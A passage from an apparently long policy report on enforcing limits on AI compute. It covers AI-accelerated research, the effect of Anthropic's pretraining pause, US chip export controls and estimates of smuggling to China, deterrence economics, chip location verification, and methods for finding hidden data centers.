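All the estimates in the table rest on data from before AI systems did much of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 assessment by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that research at Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

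Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress squares the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A rate of 3× becomes 9×, and the time for a tenfold fall drops from 2.1 years to just over one. METR's estimate can't be applied this directly because it covers overall progress at a single company, some of which may come from more compute. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure closely. But the estimate suggests that rates from 2012 to 2023 are too low for planning.

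Cheaper research also makes it easier to substitute research for compute. In the example above, a cap that halved the developer's compute raised the cost of the model from $200 million to $250 million. If AI assistance halves the cost of research, the developer needs only $100 million for it and spends $150 million in all, less than before the cap. The AI systems doing the research need chips to run on, but a limit on training runs doesn't cover those. Barnett notes that a model whose training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few, and worries that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress without another large training run.

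Anthropic soon showed restraint on one input by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimates a small effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the median estimate from the group's model is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

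The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep improving algorithms, data and reinforcement learning with the help of existing models. If efficiency grows by 3× a year, it improves by 13 percent in six weeks; at 10× a year, it improves by 30 percent. The postponed run therefore starts with better methods and should produce a better model than it would have in November. The company loses a few weeks' use of the new model, but the old one is a fairly good substitute. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give much the same explanation for the limited effect of a different measure, a wait before developers may use each new model for research.

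Restrictions that cover more of the research process work better in these models. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable, whether through training or experiments. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

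These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or from its model, which Gould and Bostock also used, so the agreement between the figures is weak evidence that they are right. A difference of two days is too small to plan around. The ranking of the measures is more believable because it follows from how many ways of making progress each one leaves open.

However, the more effective restrictions are harder to verify. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would log every job on their chips and classify it by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the records. Larsen and Dean concede that "capabilities" work is hard to define, and companies have a strong incentive to describe their experiments as safety research. An outsider can find a large data center from its power supply, but needs the company's own logs to tell whether the chips were serving customers or testing a new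 training method.

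## US chip export controls and smuggling to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, the largest attempt by any government to enforce a limit on compute. The controls restrict who may own or use the chips and leave everyone else free to train models of any size, so they are not a cap. But enforcing them raises the same problems as enforcing a cap: smugglers can earn large profits, much of the trade takes place where American police have no powers, and nobody can search every warehouse. Four years of indictments, settlements and press investigations provide enough evidence to estimate roughly most of the quantities in the enforcement model.

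### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the chip export controls. Anyone who wants to send China a chip above a set level of performance needs a license from BIS, and for most of the period its default was to refuse. The requirement also applies to resales outside the US, so a company in Malaysia needs a license to resell an Nvidia server to a buyer in China.

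BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and, in April 2025, extended the license requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The US lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the more powerful H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review. Applicants must show, among other things, that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers and that an independent laboratory in the US has tested the product. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

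A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in another country, and for years this was generally legal. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they need a license to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. Under a new rule that took effect on November 19, suppliers also need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

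The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The rule also formally scrapped a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that nobody enforced.

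### How many chips get through

Researchers estimate chip smuggling to China from indictments, press reports and trade records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

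Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. One starts with a list of every public allegation of chip diversion in 2024 or 2025, which together cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divided it by an assumed detection rate to allow for undetected schemes. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

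The other calculation starts with the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, probably between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each one sold in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

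The two results are close, but they are not fully independent because both use some of the same shipments and press investigations. Averaging them also narrows the final range, perhaps by more than the evidence justifies. Epoch AI calls a total above 300,000 almost certain, but its model gives about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Epoch AI's estimate for that year is similar, at 169,000, but Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the agreement adds little support for either figure. Epoch estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, about two thirds more than in 2024. By its estimates,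 the combined capacity of smuggled chips tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had moved on to Blackwell chips.

Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. The buyers paid $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 per chip. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to China and Hong Kong through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. At the prices discussed below, Epoch AI's median estimate implies a trade of around $12 billion, about a thousand times the value of those shipments. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents.

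### The chance of getting caught

The documented cases amount to about 45 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate and 19 percent of its upper one, but these percentages do not measure the probability of detection.

Many of the documented chips have led to no penalty. About 111,000 of the H100-equivalents on the list come from press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but those chips may not all be in China, and some may not be missing at all. Without Megaspeed, the documented cases fall to little more than a quarter of the median estimate. Even after an indictment, prosecutors still have to catch and convict the defendants before they can be penalized.

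The percentages also measure chips, not smugglers. One alleged scheme involving servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro accounts for about half of the documented total. Large schemes leave more evidence. For example, one broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Someone who moves a few dozen chips at a time probably runs a much lower risk than the average suggests.

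Most detection comes late. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to about October 2023 and filed charges in March 2026, some 29 months later. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary before then, but the buyers in China already had many of the servers. Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggling operation is easier than intercepting its goods, because catching a repeat offender once exposes the earlier deals. A broker caught late can still be punished, and that can deter others, but it doesn't take compute away from anybody in China, and a chip that has run for two years has already delivered much of its value.

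Epoch AI's total can't be used to work out the detection rate, because the rate is one of the assumptions behind it. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips are detected, with a median of 25 percent. It based this partly on research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and on corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. These comparisons are sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

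### Fines and prison terms

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors often add charges of money laundering and of smuggling, which carries up to 10 years in prison.

The largest prosecutions so far have been against individuals and small companies:

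| Case | Alleged value | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | about $2.5 billion | from October 2023 | one guilty plea; a co-founder denies the charges |
| Singapore server fraud | $390 million | reported in 2025 | three people charged |
| Greg Lui, EarthMade Computer | over $300 million | 2023–2024 | arrested October 2026 |
| Alan Hsu, Hao Global | at least $160 million | October 2024 – May 2025 | both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |

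Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Super Micro case, admitted four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors describe Sun as a "fixer" who helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer who came to check on machines that were already in China. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993, denies the charges against him, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

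Lui's alleged scheme was smaller but also relied on false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest about two years after the last of the alleged shipments. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Lui's firm more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Hsu's case moved faster, with a guilty plea in October 2025 for offenses that the Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* dates from October 2024 to May 2025.

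BIS has collected its biggest recent fines from large companies, for sales of other technology. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes three settlements. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, paid about $252 million in February 2026 for shipments worth $126 million, the highest fine the law allowed. The design-software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million in July 2025, plus forfeitures to the Justice Department. The German manufacturer Bosch, which reported its own violations, agreed to a $36 million penalty in June 2026 for $72 million in sales to Huawei.

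Bosch's penalty was half the value of the goods, a quarter of the maximum. If a company has secretly made similar sales and expects the maximum fine if caught, confessing for the same penalty rate saves it money only if it thinks the chance of BIS finding out is above 25 percent. The discount therefore gives the strongest incentive to companies that already fear getting caught.

### What a smuggler gains

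A smuggler's gain is roughly the difference between what the chips cost outside China and what buyers in China pay. Suppose a broker buys servers for *V* dollars and sells them at a markup *m*, so that a 50 percent markup means *m* = 0.5. The gain is *mV*. If the fine is twice the purchase price, the required detection probability is

p ≥ mV / 2V = m / 2

when the broker keeps the gain, and m / (m + 2) when the authorities take it away. At a 50 percent markup, the authorities need to catch a quarter of the smugglers, or a fifth if they also recover the profits.

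Epoch AI's list includes two deals with both a purchase price and a resale price. In one, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. In the other, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million.

| Markup | Broker keeps the gain | Authorities take the gain away |
|---|---|---|
| 28% ($180 million to $230 million) | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 106% ($50 million to $103 million) | 53% | 35% |
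| 200% | 100% | 50% |

In both deals, the Chinese buyer paid around $50,000 per chip. The markups differ because the purchase price works out to $25,000 per chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second, though the first figure is approximate. Epoch AI's general range for resale prices, 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, is probably a better guide. It implies a required detection probability of 25 to 50 percent.

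These figures overstate a broker's profit, because the markup also has to cover shipping, front companies and everyone else who takes a share. They also assume that the broker can pay the fine. A broker who buys $50 million of servers with a customer's money and makes a $25 million profit faces a fine of up to $100 million. If the government can collect only $30 million, the detection probability needed to deter the broker rises from 25 to 83 percent. If it can collect only $20 million, no fine would deter the broker, even if detection were certain.

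A criminal court can base the fine on the violator's gain instead. According to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*, Hsu's company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. If the violator keeps the gain, such a fine needs a detection probability of 50 percent to deter smuggling, whatever the size of the deal. At markups below 100 percent, a fine of twice the value of the goods is heavier.

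Prison matters more for deterring people with few assets. Hsu faced up to 10 years. A 20 percent chance of prison is enough to deter a broker who would earn $2 million from a deal but would give up $10 million to avoid the likely sentence. However, courts can only sentence people the police can reach, and the final buyers in China commit no offense under Chinese law. Nagin's work on crime also suggests that raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to 30 would add very little deterrence.

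The markup suggests how much risk smugglers think they are taking. A broker who accepts a 50 percent markup and expects to lose twice the value of the goods if caught must believe the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. If the broker doesn't expect to pay the full fine, the chance could be higher. According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggled capacity tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the expected sanction was clearly too low to deter many people.

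### Why tighter controls make smuggling pay more

A stricter rule makes the chips scarcer in China and raises their price there, while the price elsewhere stays about the same. The smuggler's gain grows with the price gap, but the fine depends on the value of the goods and does not keep up. When the markup doubles from 50 to 100 percent, the detection probability needed to deter smuggling doubles from 25 to 50 percent. Above a 200 percent markup, the fine can't deter anyone who keeps the profit, even if detection is certain.

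The H20 restrictions of 2025 offer some evidence that demand for smuggled chips rises when legal alternatives are blocked. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July, while US licensing rules blocked the H20, the main legal alternative. Epoch AI says gray-market demand appeared to fall when the US first lifted the restriction. It is unclear whether demand recovered after China blocked H20 imports. Blackwell chips also arrived in the same period, and buyers wanted them regardless of the restriction.

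If the authorities break up a large smuggling operation, supply falls, prices in China rise, and the remaining smugglers earn more on each chip. The higher price still deters some buyers, so enforcement reduces the total number of chips smuggled. But each further reduction takes more effort, because the reward for evading the controls grows.

The opposite policy, licensing more exports, makes smuggling less profitable because a Chinese company that can legally buy an H200 has less reason to pay a broker double for one. Licensing may improve the compliance figures, but it also gives China more compute, which the controls were meant to limit. A low rate of smuggling is therefore a poor measure of success if the government can achieve it by permitting the trade.

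By restricting rental, the November 2026 rule removes a legal substitute for smuggled chips and should increase what Chinese companies will pay for them. But violations of the rental rule should be much easier to detect than smuggled chips in transit, because a rented data center is large, stays in one place and has a commercial operator with something to lose. Smaller tenants can stay below the threshold, though operators must add up the compute of data centers that work together as one system.

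### What enforcement costs, and who pays

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025. CNAS estimates that about $55 million of that was for enforcing export controls, less than half of the $140 million that smugglers probably earned from three reported deals. The enforcement budget had been shrinking in real terms while the agency took on the new chip rules and sanctions against Russia. The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of 64 percent, and CNAS urged Congress to provide it.

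Three deals are a small sample, but a rough estimate for the whole trade makes the mismatch look worse. Prosecutors value the Super Micro servers at $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI treats them as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 660,000 in Epoch's median estimate would have cost about $12 billion. A 50 percent markup would add nearly $6 billion, most of it over two years, so smugglers and their middlemen would have shared roughly $3 billion a year before costs, more than fifty times what BIS spent on enforcement. This comparison somewhat understates the government's effort, because the FBI and other agencies also work on these cases, but BIS also has to police every other controlled product.

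CNAS expects a larger BIS budget to pay for itself through fines, noting that several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to a penalty of over $200 million. Applied Materials paid more than BIS's annual budget in one settlement. But many of the brokers in the smuggling cases have no comparable assets or reputation to protect, and a $200 million penalty against a front company may bring in almost nothing. More inspectors could well be worth the money, but mainly because they would prevent smuggling.

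CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that fines are rising and that bills in Congress could raise them further, while official training and outreach for exporters have slowed. Higher fines should make large manufacturers more careful, but not brokers from whom the government can't collect. Less training makes it more likely that honest companies will break the rules by accident.

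Lawful businesses bear another part of the cost. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule requires data centers and exporters to check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A university in Jakarta that has never dealt with China now needs a license for its chips. Former Malaysian deputy trade minister Ong Kian Ming expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at data centers across Southeast Asia, according to 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Nobody has yet estimated that loss, which may exceed what BIS spends on inspectors.

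The rule also contains a threat against governments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. This fits Pommey's argument about whom to penalize. A front company in Malaysia may have nothing to lose, but the Malaysian government does, and it can inspect buildings that American officials can't enter. A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips. However, Washington might punish a whole country for smuggling that its government tried to stop.

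### Chip location verification

American officials can visit only a small number of data centers, and the Super Micro case shows how dummy servers can fool inspectors. CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could then make regular proof a condition of importing chips.

The usual design relies on the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the reply came from at most 1,000 kilometers away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, such a reply rules out China, which is well over 1,500 kilometers away at its nearest point. A server in Hanoi, less than 200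 kilometers from the Chinese border, would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China.

Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem closer only if someone extracts its key and puts it in another machine near the server. Most errors would therefore be false alarms about lawful owners. A chip may also fail to reply because it has broken down or because its owner keeps it offline for security. Regulators would have to tolerate some missing replies, which smugglers could exploit for a while.

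The main advantage of monthly checks is that a broker would risk detection every month after smuggling the chips. Today the broker has to get past the authorities only when the chips cross the border and perhaps at one later inspection. With monthly checks, each smuggled chip would fail to reply every month, adding to the evidence. Even if investigators followed up only 5 percent of the shipments with unresponsive chips each month, they would reach 46 percent of them within a year, enough to deter a broker who sells at a 50 percent markup and can pay the fine.

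Early warning would help even against a broker who could not pay a fine, because a supplier could refuse to sell more chips to a customer whose earlier chips had stopped reporting. The alleged Super Micro scheme ran for more than two years, and a supplier that cut off the intermediary after three months would have stopped most of it without a fine or trial. A smuggler could set up new front companies, but each one would get fewer chips before the supplier cut it off.

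The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on controlled chips before export. Exporters who learned that a chip had been diverted would have to tell BIS. The requirement would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install location-verification software. It also wouldn't stop smuggled chips from working normally in China. The next section covers how to find chips that are already installed and don't report their location.

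As a cheaper measure, CNAS also recommends that BIS require a notice each time a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. Inspectors would then know how many chips each company should have, and could spot a discrepancy like the one at Megaspeed without waiting for journalists to find it. CNAS's other proposals include rewards for whistleblowers.

### Do the controls work?

US export controls have not kept advanced chips out of China. Smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, and dealers sell them openly. At the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, smuggled chips supply more of China's compute than legal imports and domestic production combined. CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

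Supporters can reply that the controls only need to make compute scarcer and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, or between 8 and 9 percent of the world's stock. That is a small share for the world's second-largest economy and the main rival of the US in AI. The controls don't fully explain it, because Chinese companies also invest less in data centers and the figures leave out chips they had been renting abroad.

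The markup on smuggled chips works like a tax. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year. At that rate, a 50 percent markup puts a buyer one year behind in compute per dollar, and a 100 percent markup puts them 1.7 years behind. Better algorithms help a Chinese developer reach a fixed level of capability with less compute, but American developers get them too, so the gap does not close.

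Smuggled chips are also less useful for training than the same number of chips held by one developer, because so many go to separate buyers. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections between them. The largest schemes may have supplied clusters of that size, but much of the gray market serves companies that want to run models or train small ones.

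High prices also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. The hardware is known for 22 notable models built entirely in China by early 2025, and only two of them used Chinese chips, so the switch to domestic chips had hardly begun. As more companies switch, both smuggling and the export controls will matter less.

How much leakage is acceptable depends on what a limit is for. A country that wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate smuggling that takes more of the rival's money and time than it saves. Much less leakage is acceptable under a ban on dangerous training runs, because one violation may be enough to do the harm. A total of 660,000 H100-equivalents would make 66 clusters of 10,000, the size used in the earlier training-run examples.

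## The search for hidden data centers

To find chips that are already running and don't report their location, inspectors have to find the building that houses them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how that search gets harder as the building gets smaller. It considers an international agreement that requires monitoring at every site above a certain size. To enforce the agreement, governments would have to monitor declared sites, track newly made chips, and find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring and tracking, which a later section covers, to keep working as the size limit falls. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, which would leave the agreement covering only the compute that its members chose to declare.

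If governments can track every new chip, they need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins. After that the hidden stock can only shrink, because chips wear out and their owners can't replace them.

### Why the cooling equipment matters

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Other estimates are a little higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 13 MW per 10,000. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which comes to about 14 MW for 10,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each.

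A building usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to get rid of 10 MW of heat. These towers are uneconomic below about 5 to 10 MW, so few small buildings have them. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square meters, the size of a supermarket. A row of tall cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small, and an analyst can see it from space.

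Cooling equipment also shows roughly how much compute is inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating how much heat a building's cooling equipment can remove from the number and size of its fans. One Google building in Omaha had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the researchers calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure. The researchers also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because the three features together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory.

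A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents produces only about 1 MW of heat and has no cooling towers. It typically uses air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container and can use packaged air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of US commercial buildings have. Analysts can still see this equipment, but it doesn't help them identify a data center.

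The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the first section's assumptions about how much training an H100 can do.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers at least this large | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | large towers or chillers | some of the 335 to 1,325 below | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
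| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 |

The last column shows the limits on training runs that satellites could help enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements with ceilings between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27, so a violator who wanted to get there sooner would have to build a much larger site, which would be easier to see. But a violator could reach 10^24 in a month with only 1,000 H100s.

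Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same equipment. The flights also need access to the country's airspace, which a government hiding a data center is unlikely to grant.

### How firm is the 10,000-chip limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten set their threshold at 10 MW mainly because of one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer released a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

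Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that finds 30 percent of small data centers would miss four in a row 24 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range, which is equivalent to about 3,000 to 10,000 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open-source study can show that detection is possible at 10,000, but not that it is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may also have methods that public research doesn't reflect. Both points suggest the true limit is lower than 10,000.

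Other evidence suggests that analysts could miss some larger sites. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's researchers found some of these buildings in Mississippi because a news report had named the county and they recognized the design from a site in Indiana. They expect cooling without obvious outdoor fans to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

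All these results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

The limit also depends on heat, and newer chips produce less heat for the same work. Once chips perform twice as many operations per watt as the H100, a 10 MW site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Inspectors who can find every site above 10 MW would then miss sites with twice as much compute as before. Better algorithms make violators even harder to find by reducing the compute they need.

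### Electricity records and chip owners

Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center uses about as much electricity at night as during the day. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could therefore look for large, steady loads. If they looked for loads of 10 MW, the list would be fairly short. A 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is probably an undercount, because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The survey also predates most of the recent boom in AI construction.

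Like data centers, smelters, chip factories and paper mills draw large, steady loads around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 of them with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Electricity records are nearly useless for finding a 100-kilowatt data center, since millions of US businesses have loads of a similar size and many of them run refrigerators or telephone equipment all night. Inspectors also need the utility's help, which they may not get in a country that is breaking the agreement.

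Investigators can use sales records to find out who bought AI chips, rather than searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. The total appears to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's compute.

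Most AI compute can be traced to its owners because ownership is so concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own more than 70 percent of it. The remaining 4.5 million chips are much harder to assign to specific owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixed group of other owners that it does not fully break down.

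Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a judgment about what further work would find, and the bound is very loose, because a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 or 10,000 sites of 100. A chip's owner is also easier to identify than its location. An investigator who knows that a company bought 20,000 chips still has to find out where they are, though a known company can be required to say.

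Epoch AI has also tried to locate the chips, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its catalog covered 15 percent of the world's chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The catalog concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the US, so its coverage depends partly on where the researchers choose to look. The researchers warn that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW site is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail.

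Smaller sites leave fewer documents and employ fewer people who might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) also identify suppliers of other specialized data-center equipment as a source of information. They expect satellite images and public reports to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites, because inspectors can go inside and determine whether a site is a hidden data center.

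### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one of 20,000 candidate sites is a hidden data center. Investigators have a test, based on images and electricity records, that always flags a hidden data center and wrongly flags 1 percent of other sites. The test will flag the hidden data center and about 200 other sites, so if inspectors pick a flagged site at random, the chance that it is the hidden one is about 1 in 200.

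With *N* candidate sites, a false-alarm rate *f*, and a probability *d* that the test flags the hidden site, the average number of false alarms for each hidden site found is

N × f / d.

As the size limit falls, there are more candidates, more of them resemble a data center, and the test is more likely to miss the real one. The table assumes that each visit costs $50,000 and that inspectors visit every flagged site.

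| Candidates | False-alarm rate | Chance of flagging the hidden site | False alarms per find | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 10 | $500,000 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 100% | 200 | $10 million |
| 20,000 | 1% | 50% | 400 | $20 million |
| 20,000 | 5% | 50% | 2,000 | $100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 50% | 20,000 | $1 billion |

The first row approximates a search for sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is cheap. The other rows are guesses about sites with 100, because Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate for Clymer's program or any other method. Chinese universities paid $30,000 per chip. At that price, 100 chips cost about $3 million, which is less than the search costs in every row but the first.

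More money for inspections can't always deter violations, because inspectors who visit only flagged sites can't achieve a detection probability above *d*. To deter a $100 million violation with a $300 million fine, they need to catch one violator in three. If *d* is 50 percent, they must visit two thirds of the flagged sites. If *d* is 30 percent, they would catch too few violators even by visiting every flagged site.

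A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Among 20,000 sites, two tests that each wrongly flag 1 percent would then leave 2 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent. For false alarms that seems too optimistic, because cooling equipment removes the heat that the electricity produces. A hospital with large chillers on its roof probably also has a large electricity bill, so both tests would wrongly flag it. Tips from employees are more valuable for ruling out false alarms, since employees have no reason to report a hospital for training AI just because it has large chillers.

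The ratio also depends on how many people break the rule. With 50 hidden sites among the 20,000 instead of one, there would be only 4 false alarms for each find. Inspections therefore look least productive when nearly everybody complies. A legislature that judged the inspectors by what they found might cut their budget while the ban was working.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

No government has yet had to search its territory for forbidden AI data centers, but China has tried to stop another kind of large-scale computing. In June 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, in which it had led the world.

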